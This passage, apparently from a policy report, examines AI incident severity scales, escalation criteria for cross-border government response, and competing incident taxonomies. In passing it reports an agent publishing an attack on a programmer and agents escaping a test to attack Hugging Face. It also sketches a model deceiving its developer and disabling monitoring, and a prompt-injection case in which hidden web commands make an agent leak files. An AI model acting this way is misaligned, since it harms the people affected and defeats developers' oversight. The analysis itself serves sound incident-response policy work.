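| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | Severity of potential harm from mental health advice | Intraclass correlation 0.19 |
| *Farsight* | Severity of possible harms from AI applications | Weighted kappa 0.09 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, and several of the samples are small. But they suggest that people agree more easily on what kind of event occurred, as in the study by Mengesha and colleagues, than on how severe it was.

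Clear definitions may help. *Farsight* (2024) asked raters only how strongly they agreed that "this harm is severe" and gave them no thresholds. The MIT reviewers had detailed instructions and did better, but the tasks were too different to prove that the instructions were the reason.

Instructions are less likely to resolve a disagreement about principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts assessed an AI's answers about mental health. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, and their differences were systematic because they followed different clinical approaches. If Irish and Canadian regulators differed in this way, averaging their ratings would hide a real disagreement about policy.

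Language models could make ratings more uniform. In the MIT pilot, several matched or exceeded the human baseline for severity, meaning that their ratings agreed with the reviewers' final joint rating at least as well as the reviewers' initial ratings had agreed with each other. That baseline was low, at 0.31. How often a model repeated its own answers ranged from 69% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. Countries that used the same model could get consistent ratings, but they would also share its mistakes.

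### The case for a single number

An official with 300 reports has to read them in some order, and any order implies a judgment about which harms matter more. Supporters of a single severity score would rather make that judgment once, in a published formula, than leave it to whoever is on duty. The US cyber scoring system takes this approach. A number is also quick to send and easy to understand in another language.

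*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a severity metric that uses only the order of the levels. It assumes that level 4 is worse than level 2, but not that it is twice as bad.

Two of the same researchers have since moved towards measuring severity on several dimensions. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) point out that the MIT data they used contains 30 severity ratings for each incident, covering the direct, indirect and inferred effects of ten kinds of harm. They argue that a single score loses some of this information.

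Their alternative extends the Gini index, a statistic best known for measuring income inequality, to measure how concentrated the ratings are for each kind of harm. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the highest values. These values may help a government decide which kinds of harm to study, but an official can't use them to decide which of Monday's four reports to open first.

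### What a single number hides

Gomez and colleagues argue that numerical levels contain value judgments, because they put deaths, distress and damage to democracy on a shared scale. On the MIT FutureTech table, the retailer's $5 million loss gets the same number as the worker's death. Mylius states that equal levels in different categories are not equivalent. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative lets users sort incidents by their highest score in any category, and sorting this way treats equal levels as equivalent.

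Sorting by the highest score also does not account for harm spread across categories. The deepfakes and chatbot harms that Gomez and colleagues tested each reached level 3 in several categories, yet both would rank below an incident that reached level 4 in only one.

Numerical thresholds also give more weight to harms that people can count, such as deaths and financial losses, than to distress or humiliation. The MIT tracker's new category for psychological harm partly addresses this problem. However, the tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

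Risk rankings also depend on the evidence used. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared experts' ranking of security risks in language models with a ranking based on incidents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips commands into text that a model reads, ranked first among experts but 12th in the incident data. Misinformation ranked 13th among experts but 2nd in the incident data. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement between the two rankings, was 0.20, with a margin of error that included no agreement beyond chance. An authority could therefore prioritize reports very differently depending on whether it relied on expert opinion or past incidents.

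Supporters can answer that publishing a formula at least makes its value judgments visible, so critics can argue about them. This is a good reply if the authority publishes the weights and the separate scores behind each total, but a much weaker one if a foreign government receives only the total.

### Adjusting for vulnerable people

The same output can do more harm to some people than to others. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions, which is more dangerous if the user already has psychosis. They want severity scales to account for these differences. AI developers already estimate some users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but severity ratings do not use this information.

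The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) offers a modest precedent for severity ratings that depend partly on who was exposed. At level 2, it has one dose threshold for members of the public and another for radiation workers.

The simplest adjustment would be to raise a rating by one level when the people affected are vulnerable, but that could count their vulnerability twice. If the chatbot's Irish user went to hospital because she had kidney disease, the hospital stay already reflects her vulnerability. The adjustment makes more sense for people who were exposed but not yet hurt. If 2% of the 40,000 people who saw the advice had kidney disease, 800 were in particular danger, and a report could give that number instead of raising the rating.

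Countries would still have to agree on who counts as vulnerable. They might easily agree on children but disagree about, say, poor people or migrants. Developers would also need sensitive information about their users, so it would be safer to send authorities a total or an estimate than individual records.

### Separate ratings as a middle course

A scheme could instead keep a separate rating for each kind of harm and record other important facts beside it. The chatbot report might then look like this:

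| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Physical harm so far | 2 of 5 |
| Financial loss so far | 1 of 5 |
| Worst likely outcome | Several deaths |
| People exposed | 40,000, including about 800 at high risk |
| Countries | Ireland, Canada, United States |
| Still happening? | Yes |

An official could see at once why this report should come before the retailer's loss. Each country could also sort the same reports by its own priorities, one by possible deaths and another by the number of people exposed.

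But separate ratings do not make people agree. The MIT reviewers rated ten categories separately, and their kappa was still only 0.31. The main advantage of separate ratings is that officials can see where they disagree. If Ireland rates the physical harm 2 and Canada rates it 3, they can discuss that difference, but they would learn very little from totals of 41 and 58. Filling in more fields also takes longer, which is a serious drawback in the first few hours of an incident.

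No current AI severity scale is consistent enough for one country's total score to determine another's response. For now, the evidence favours sharing separate ratings and the facts behind them across borders, and letting each authority calculate its own total to prioritise the incidents it handles.

### A test with real reports

An experiment could test whether one overall severity score works better than separate ratings. Researchers could choose about 200 past incidents and give officials in several countries only the information available in the first day or two. One group would use an overall score, a second would use separate ratings, and a third would use separate ratings adjusted for vulnerability. Each official would have a limited time to decide which 20 incidents to examine first.

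A sample of this size is realistic. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) measured agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents involving children, before the raters discussed their answers. The MIT researchers also plan a study larger than their ten-incident pilot, although it will focus on automated classification.

The researchers would need to measure agreement between countries as well as within them. If Irish officials agreed with one another but consistently differed from Canadian ones, clearer instructions might not help, and the two countries would need to discuss their priorities.

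Agreement among officials would not be enough, since they could all ignore psychological harm. An independent panel that includes people who have suffered different kinds of harm should therefore decide in advance which cases deserved urgent attention, based on what eventually became known about them. If the single score put as many of those cases in the top 20 as the separate ratings did, and took less time, there would be a strong argument for it. If it repeatedly missed cases of distress or discrimination, the time saved would not justify using it alone.

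## When an incident should be escalated to other governments

Severity ratings can help an official decide which incident report to read first, but not whether to tell another government about the incident. AI laws specify when a company must report to its regulator, but seldom when that regulator should warn its counterparts abroad. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for this decision, so they developed eight in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

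The EU is a partial exception, because national authorities must pass reports of serious incidents to the Commission. But the AI Act does not oblige the Commission to warn countries outside the EU, and reports of near misses can be slow to reach the AI Office. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer may wait to include near-miss details until a four-weekly update on an unresolved serious incident, or until a final report up to 60 days after resolving the incident.

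Gomez and colleagues give three reasons why one government may be unable to handle an incident alone. It may see only part of what happened, it may have no power over the company, or the incident may develop faster than its officials can respond. Portugal could face all three in the hypothetical dosing case.

### The channels that exist

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. A channel for stopping a faulty update has to be fast, while one for sharing research findings can be useful even if it is slow.

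Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena think the United States should want such an arrangement because the AI Office will receive information relevant to American security. In July 2026 they wrote about the "upfront costs" of setting one up, which suggests that none was in place yet.

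California's SB 53 lets officials forward a report only to American recipients, so a Canadian regulator would depend on the US federal government to pass it on. The yearly summary from Cal OES will not help much, because its data will be anonymous and aggregated, so a reader could not tell which product to check. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' disclosures about their internal use of models, which may be the information most relevant to national security.

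The network of national AI institutes seems well placed to share incident warnings, though its recent work is on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI (2026). Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and the UK became its coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Staff who test the same models could help explain a strange failure, but testing them does not create a duty to pass on incident reports.

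The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the US-China summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still presented the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If each government decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to mention, it could fail to report the ones the other most wants to hear about.

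Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a broader and less urgent arrangement, a voluntary pilot in which countries share reports of AI failures and near misses. It would begin with shared incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but nobody set a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

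| Channel | What it could carry | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 78(5) | Confidential information between EU authorities and foreign regulators | In law, but depends on confidentiality arrangements |
| SB 53 | Developers' reports to other American officials | In force; no direct route abroad |
| Network of AI institutes | Methods for testing models | Active, but focused on evaluation |
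| US–China line | Rapid warnings of serious incidents | Under development on 12 November |
| Singapore's pilot | Failures and near misses | Proposed in October |

There is little public evidence that any of these channels has yet carried an incident report, so cybersecurity teams are probably still the best contacts in an emergency. The London think tank Chatham House recommends building on existing channels and preparing crisis tools so that governments can respond without waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

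### How health and nuclear officials decide

Health ministries have long had to decide when to tell other countries about a local problem. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 states have agreed to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". Annex 2 gives a short procedure for deciding which events meet this description.

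Four diseases always require notification to WHO: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment, even if it does not know the cause.

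A government can notify WHO early without declaring an emergency, because WHO's director-general decides separately, with advice from a committee, whether to declare one.

The four questions adapt quite well to AI. The table applies them to three hypothetical cases, with restrictions on a product in place of restrictions on travel:

| Question | Medical chatbot gives dangerous doses in several countries | Hiring tool used in one country discriminates | Thief copies the weights of a leading model |
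|---|---|---|---|
| Serious? | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Unusual? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could spread abroad? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could lead to restrictions? | Yes | Unlikely | Perhaps |
| Notify? | Yes | No | Yes |

The theft would qualify before it hurt anyone, which it would not under SB 53. The hiring tool is more debatable. If a foreign company supplied it, customers in other countries might have the same problem, and an official who knew this would answer yes to the third question.

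Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted within months of the Chernobyl disaster, a state must notify others if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and matter for safety there. This duty does not depend on a severity rating. The state must give the countries that may be physically affected the time, place and nature of the accident, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

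Nuclear officials can use wind data to work out which countries are at risk. For an AI product, the nearest equivalent is the customer list, which the developer holds. An AI treaty modeled on nuclear notification would therefore work only if the developer's home government could get that list quickly. The WHO model avoids this problem because every notification goes to one central body, but AI has no such body.

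### The eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues borrowed from both regimes, as well as from finance, cybersecurity and aviation. They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

| | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the event? | Continue |
| 2 | Is the system within the scheme's scope? | Continue |
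| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has someone taken dangerous model weights without confirmed containment, or does the developer lack confirmed control? | Escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the event share a root cause with recent ones? | Assess them together |
| 5 | Has any single kind of harm reached level 4 of 5? | Escalate |
| 6 | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | Escalate |
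| 7 | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Could a near miss have reached level 4, and could the same fault affect other systems? | Alert |

An event that fails either of the first two tests, or passes through all eight without a result, is a "discard". Harm that is spreading across borders also produces an alert if it is reversible and other countries don't need to act to contain it. An alert only shares information or offers help.

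The immediate triggers are the AI counterpart of smallpox in disease reporting. Gomez and colleagues justify them by arguing that the time to intervene is short, severe and permanent harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the consequences. For example, a developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but cannot learn what the thief does with them. The list will need revision as models change. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that held expert discussions on "red lines" for AI, expects incident monitoring to provide the evidence for this.

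The test for shared causes resembles DORA's rule on recurring failures at banks, but applies across companies. Two events count as related if they happen within about 30 days and share a technical cause, such as the same model. The window is 60 days for events in a similar setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models, which takes longer to notice. A single company can usually check only for technical causes, because finding the other two kinds of link requires reports from several developers.

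To score permanent damage, an assessor considers four stages of recovery: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and repairing the effects on society. The assessor gives each stage a value *D* between 0 (full recovery) and 1 (no recovery). If someone has poisoned a model's training data, the company might withdraw the model within an hour, so *D* for stopping the harm is close to 0. But if the only fix is to retrain the model and that is too expensive, *D* for restoring the technology is close to 1. Early in an incident the assessor uses the worst plausible value, because a government can downgrade a case later but cannot recover time lost by responding late.

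Read literally, the test for cross-border harm allows escalation whenever harm is confirmed in two countries, however minor it is. If a toy robot bruised one child in Spain and another in France, the case would qualify as an international incident. A minimum severity level would prevent this, or such cases could be classed as alerts instead.

Assessors can also interpret the same event differently under these criteria. The Lisbon near miss looks like an alert, but an assessor who counts only the one patient in danger might rate a single death at level 3 and therefore classify the near miss as a discard. An assessor who treats the faulty update as harm that is still spreading, and that only Canada can stop, would escalate.

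### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten real incidents and to variations on each. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual deepfakes, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
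| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss; researchers found the flaw |
| Chatbot users suffered delusions, dependence and self-harm | Escalate | Permanent harm across borders |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did it |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
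| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI did not alert police to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Level 4–5 harm to democracy |
| A linked Russian network seeded false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4–5 harm to democracy |

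The deepfakes and the psychological harm almost failed to qualify for escalation. Both stay at level 3 in every category in the paper's main discussion, because the descriptions of level 4 concern tangible outcomes. The scale also made no allowance for children, although nearly 10% of the Grok content that one group of investigators recovered showed minors in sexual activities.

Both cases escalated only because they crossed borders. The evidence of this was strong for the deepfakes, since regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. The documented deaths and hospital stays linked to chatbots were mostly American, so Gomez and colleagues inferred international harm from the products' worldwide use. A stricter assessor might have asked for a confirmed case in a second country.

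The scores vary within the paper. The detailed results rate the psychological harm at level 4 overall, while another passage puts the deepfakes, taken together, at 4 or 5. Part of the difference may come from adding up many small harms instead of rating each category. Still, if one team can reach different levels for the same case, officials in different governments probably will too.

The assessment of the ricin case is also open to challenge. Under the criteria, an assessor should provisionally keep a case when the evidence about AI's role is incomplete. Nobody outside the investigation knew whether the accused, a doctor, had used a chatbot, so another assessor could have kept the case. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped to make the poison, the case would have been escalated at once.

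The Russian campaign's four component incidents were spread over many months, so the framework's time windows could expire before anyone saw a connection. If one incident happened in January and the next in May, even the 90-day window would have closed. The framework has no way to reopen a window when new evidence appears. It also groups incidents by shared technology, behaviour or setting, and has no category for a shared adversary.

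Three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any developer's systems, so better data from AI companies would not have solved this. Intelligence analysts, journalists and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, connected the incidents. The researchers could therefore classify the campaign as an escalation in hindsight, but officials applying the same criteria at the time might have seen only unrelated smaller events.

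Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and did the assessments, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. They also deliberately chose difficult cases, so their results don't show that half of all AI incidents need an international response. The exercise is good evidence of where the framework fails, but much weaker evidence that two governments would use it in the same way.

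### Harm that never stops

Psychological harm from chatbots poses a further problem because it is continuous and spread over many people, with no clear start or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment", such as a chatbot distorting a user's sense of reality. It found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

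Harm from AI products used worldwide always meets the cross-border test. Escalating it permanently would make escalation meaningless, but governments that ignore it will not notice when it gets worse.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banking. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common or how severe the harm is. Suppose a company has 100 million weekly users and a normal rate of 0.07%, and regulators set the tolerance at 0.09%:

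| Situation | Weekly users | Share showing signs | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 100 million | 0.07% | 70,000 | No escalation |
| After a faulty update | 100 million | 0.11% | 110,000 | Escalate |
| After the user base doubles | 200 million | 0.07% | 140,000 | No escalation |

The method flags the faulty update but not the case in the last row, which has the most people in difficulty. Regulators would therefore need a tolerance for the number of people in difficulty as well as the rate.

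They would also need a fixed baseline. If a regulator compared each quarter only with the one before, and tolerated rises of up to 10%, a rate that grew by 5% a quarter would never be flagged, even though it would be 48% higher after two years.

Even a simple tolerance requires data that governments do not have. OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, so governments cannot combine their figures into one baseline until companies agree on definitions. Both companies published one-off studies, but a tolerance requires regular measurement. Regulators would also want figures by country and age group, and a note of any change in how the company detects the harm, because a more sensitive filter could make the harm appear to rise suddenly.

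Setting the tolerance is partly a political decision, because it implies that some level of harm is normal. A health minister would be uncomfortable announcing that 70,000 people a week is acceptable. But without a public limit, each company sets its own privately. Anthropic found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and there is no agreed rule for deciding whether that rise should have prompted a warning.

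### Objections from governments and companies

Companies worry that a report could reveal trade secrets, teach attackers how to repeat an exploit, or help someone sue. A note from the AI Incident Database argues that companies withhold incident records largely because evidence of harm can support a lawsuit. Governments also have secrets to protect, especially if an intelligence agency discovered the problem.

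A first warning to other governments could contain less than the full report. It could give the product, the version, the danger and the safest immediate step, and leave out the exploit. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post, proposes that officials justify secrecy by naming a specific risk, and that someone review the decision later. This is sensible, though a warning can be too vague to use. An official in Singapore who learns only that "a medical product" has a fault cannot do much.

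The objection from sovereignty is harder to answer. A government may not want foreign officials involved in its affairs, and it may expect other countries to punish it for reporting an incident. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. If a country reports a fault in its leading AI product, other countries might likewise block the product. The countries with the largest AI companies would have the most incidents to report, and they would also be hurt most by such bans.

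Supporters can reply that a notification need not give anyone else control. Gomez and colleagues intend their criteria as a common reference point and leave the response to each country. This approach addresses interference better than it addresses commercial punishment. An agreement could ask governments to restrict only the affected version and to lift the restrictions once the company has fixed it. But the health regulations also discourage unnecessary restrictions, and this did not help South Africa.

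Some governments would struggle to respond even if they were warned. The criteria ask whether the affected country has enough capacity, which nobody can work out in the middle of an incident. Under the health regulations, countries assess themselves every year on 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues want a similar questionnaire for AI, so that others know in advance which countries may need help.

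Military systems are the largest gap. The assessors excluded the Israeli targeting case, even though the written criteria propose no excluded domains. It would have been the most severe of the ten, probably level 5. According to the reports, which the Israeli military disputes, people spent about 20 seconds reviewing each of 37,000 targets. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "refer out" option that would send such cases to defence bodies and keep a record of them.

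Governments would probably refuse to report on their weapons to a civilian AI body, but the nuclear convention shows that a partial compromise is possible. It covers all reactors, wherever they are, including military ones, but makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. An AI agreement could similarly cover a fault in a commercial model even if an army also uses it, without requiring anyone to disclose how the army does so.

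Finally, an escalation could be a false alarm. Officials might blame AI for an ordinary software failure, or blame a foreign government for an agent that escaped from a private company's test, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face. If false alarms were frequent, people would stop reading the warnings. A mistaken accusation between rival powers could itself be dangerous.

Two features of existing proposals would reduce the harm from mistakes. An alert lets a government share a suspicion without mobilising anyone, much as notifying WHO does not declare an emergency. The forum post on the first 72 hours recommends that governments exchange limited evidence through a technical channel before they publicly blame anyone abroad. Neither feature helps if officials are afraid to withdraw a warning, so each notice should state how confident its sender is and when to expect an update.

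### What joint exercises could show

Most of these disagreements are about how officials would behave, which governments can partly test with tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an invented incident as new information arrives. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) recommends these exercises because they reveal thresholds that seem clear when read but are hard to apply under time pressure, such as the AI Act's wording on fundamental rights.

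An international version could give teams from Portugal, Canada and Singapore only the facts that each country would have. The organisers might include a fault that causes one minor case in each country, an alarming event that turns out not to involve AI, and a commercial system with a military customer. They could record how often the teams chose the same outcome, how long the teams took to connect the three minor cases, and which missing fact delayed them. They would also learn whether any participant had the legal authority to send the report.

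The organisers could also compare rules by giving half the teams the eight criteria and the other half a version of WHO's four questions. If both groups escalated the same cases but the four questions took ten minutes instead of two hours, the shorter test would be better for the first day of an incident. If the shorter test missed patterns that develop slowly, governments could use it for urgent cases and keep the full criteria for a monthly review.

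Participants would probably share information more freely in an exercise than in a real crisis, because they would have no real markets or secrets to protect. The organisers could make the exercise more realistic by giving each team a private reason to stay quiet, such as a national company about to sell shares. An exercise also cannot show how many false alarms an escalation rule would produce in a normal year. Officials would have to apply the rule to a large, unselected sample of past reports to estimate that.

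## Whether countries need one taxonomy or a way to translate between several

Officials who tested an escalation rule on past reports from several countries would soon find that each country had sorted its reports differently. Governments could adopt one taxonomy, or keep their own and publish mappings (tables that translate one scheme's categories into another's). They could also agree only on the facts that every report should contain, and let each country sort the reports as it likes.

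### The case for a common record

The OECD wants countries to agree on what reports should contain before they build separate systems, because Perset and colleagues expect later alignment to be costly and inefficient. They began with 88 candidate criteria from four sources: AIID, AIM, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as country and sector, and added 19 others they considered essential, such as the amount of harm.

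| Group | Examples | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, date, country, product | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Harm details | Severity, type of harm | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| People and planet | Who was affected | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic context | Industry, breadth of deployment | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Data and input | Link to training data | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| AI model | Link to the model, usage rights | 15 | 3 | 0 |
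| Task and output | Task, level of autonomy | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Other information | Action taken | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 88 | 29 | 7 |

The seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the product's name and version, and the number of people harmed are optional. This makes sense for a form anyone can fill in, since a patient may not know which version of a product a hospital uses. It is an odd choice for cross-border response, because a reporter can leave out the product and the country but must choose a severity level, on which people often disagree. Perset and colleagues do allow authorities to make more criteria mandatory.

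By late 2026, the most visible users of the 29 criteria were standards bodies, which had based a draft international standard and a European data format on them. The European Commission also says in its draft guidance on Article 73 that it intends to align with the OECD's framework, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, though this falls short of adopting it.

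Dixon and Frase, in a 2025 report for Georgetown's CSET, build on the OECD's definition but want a more demanding system. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, each report would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Reporting would be mandatory for every incident, however minor, and for near misses. Dixon and Frase also want technical documents, such as the developer's description of the model, and information on how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. An investigator would find all this useful, but a hospital pharmacist could supply very little of it, so the developer would have to send a second report.

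An AI company that sells the same product everywhere would save money if every country asked for the same information. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and managing risk. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that its chief executive had already proposed a forum to set accepted standards. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company has also asked Congress for national safety rules that include incident reporting. Governments could make their approaches compatible by mapping their schemes onto one another, without making them identical.

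### Why several taxonomies can coexist

Sidhu and colleagues' call to reconcile legal definitions does not extend to taxonomies, which can answer different questions about the same event.

Suppose an AI agent reads a web page containing hidden commands and sends a user's private files to a stranger. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) would classify the developer's failure to filter the page properly as a system factor and the malicious page as a contextual factor. An investigation would also check for a cognitive error, such as the agent misunderstanding its task. The developer can fix the filter and the customer can block the page, so each benefits from a different label. A privacy regulator would need a third label, for the harm to the user.

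Taxonomies also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories would make them useful again but break comparisons with older records. If every country used the same taxonomy, a revision would break those comparisons for all of them at once.

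Even Sidhu and colleagues, however, say that analysing trends across many incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Agarwal and Nene see the lack of one as a serious obstacle. When they compared AIID with AIAAIC in 2024, only five of the 26 public fields in their proposed schema appeared in both: the incident's number, title and date, and the system's developer and deployer.

Countries that adopt the same definition may still interpret it differently. Agarwal and Nene doubt that a copyright lawsuit over the training of AI models fits the OECD's definition of an incident, but another reader could easily decide that it does.

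### Ten reports under two laws

An invented example shows why translating labels loses information. Suppose an official has ten reports of events to which a frontier developer's model clearly contributed. The table applies the legal definitions in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 to these events, ignoring which companies must report. For the EU, it follows the Commission's draft guidance. DLA Piper notes that the guidance's examples of serious harm to health include a hospital stay and even a temporary impairment of a bodily function.

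| | Event | People harmed | Property damage | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medical chatbot gives a wrong dose | 1 death | None | Serious | Not critical |
| 2 | Same chatbot gives another wrong dose | 1 person in hospital | None | Serious | Not critical |
| 3 | Hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | 5,000 applicants, no injuries | None | Serious | Not critical |
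| 4 | Farm system poisons a crop | None | €400,000 | Serious | Not critical |
| 5 | Model gives expert help with a chemical weapon | 60 serious injuries | None | Serious | Critical |
| 6 | Agent attacks factories' computers without human oversight | None | $2 billion | Serious | Critical |
| 7 | Developer loses control of an agent, which moves a robot arm | 1 bruise | None | Not serious | Critical |
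| 8 | Model deceives its developer and disables monitoring, outside a test | None | None | Not serious | Critical |
| 9 | Thief copies a model's weights | None | None | Not serious | Not critical |
| 10 | Chatbot gives bad diet advice | 1 headache | None | Not serious | Not critical |

Reports 1 and 5 are both serious in the EU, but only report 5 is critical in California, so any mapping from the EU label to the California label must get one of them wrong. The reverse mapping has the same problem, because reports 5 and 7 are both critical in California but only report 5 is serious in the EU.

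| | Critical in California | Not critical in California |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious in the EU** | 2 reports | 4 reports |
| **Not serious in the EU** | 2 reports | 2 reports |

An official who guessed "not critical" every time would be right on six of the ten reports. Knowing the EU labels would not improve this score. "Not critical" is still the best guess for the six serious reports, where it is right four times, and either guess is right twice among the other four. A different set of reports would give a different score, but a single pair such as 1 and 5 rules out a perfect mapping.

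More detailed labels would help only a little. If the EU label specified the kind of harm, reports 2 and 5 would both have the label "serious harm to health", although one involved a single patient and the other involved 60 victims of a chemical weapon.

An official who has the facts can work out both labels. The 60 serious injuries in report 5 meet the EU's test for harm to health and exceed California's threshold for a model that helped with a weapon. The bruise in report 7 is too minor to meet the EU's test, but in California any injury counts if the developer has lost control of the model.

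Facts also remain useful when a law changes. For example, the 60 injuries in report 5 would not have met the threshold of 100 in the earlier version of the RAISE Act. Readers can tell this from the number of injuries, but not from the label "critical".

Some labels still depend on judgement. Report 8 is critical only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the table assumes. Assigning labels also requires enough detail about the incident. The OECD's form has options for deaths and injuries but does not separate serious injuries from minor ones, so "60 injuries" could all be minor. It also has no field for loss of control, stolen weights or deception, so an official would have to find these in the written description.

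Translation has a more basic limit, because it only works on reports that were sent. If each authority received only the events covered by its own law, European officials would see reports 1 to 6 and Californian officials would see reports 5 to 8. Neither would receive report 9, on the stolen weights. A common record would not fix this, so countries have good reason to reconcile their legal definitions even if they keep their own taxonomies.

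### Standards, schemas and ontologies

The main attempt at a single international record is ISO/IEC 25870, a planned standard from two international standards bodies. According to its editor, Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the OECD asked in spring 2025 for its framework to become a standard. The working draft has 36 data elements and is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's 29. Its drafters have also compared it with the EU AI Act and SB 53, so it could fill some of the gaps in the OECD's form. Publication is planned for October 2027.

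The draft defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm" and expressly includes near misses, which are hazards under the OECD's definitions. Two countries could therefore use almost the same form and still mean different things by "incident", and adding their totals would overstate the number of harmful events.

BSI's original proposal, *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, was for a "common reporting framework", but ISO now lists the project under a narrower title, as a standard on "data elements". Garris says the standard will not cover when to report an incident, who should report it and to whom, or who should run the reporting system. Governments would still have to settle those questions, on which their laws differ most.

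ETSI, a European standards body, has chosen a looser design. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) specifies a short directory record that gives the location of a collection of incident data and a contact for it. Any connected server can hold and copy these records, so the system needs no central database. ETSI found that people working on AI safety and AI security need different information, and it planned a common format based on the OECD's structure and a separate one for security. A Portuguese official could use the directory to find a Canadian database but would still need to know what its labels meant.

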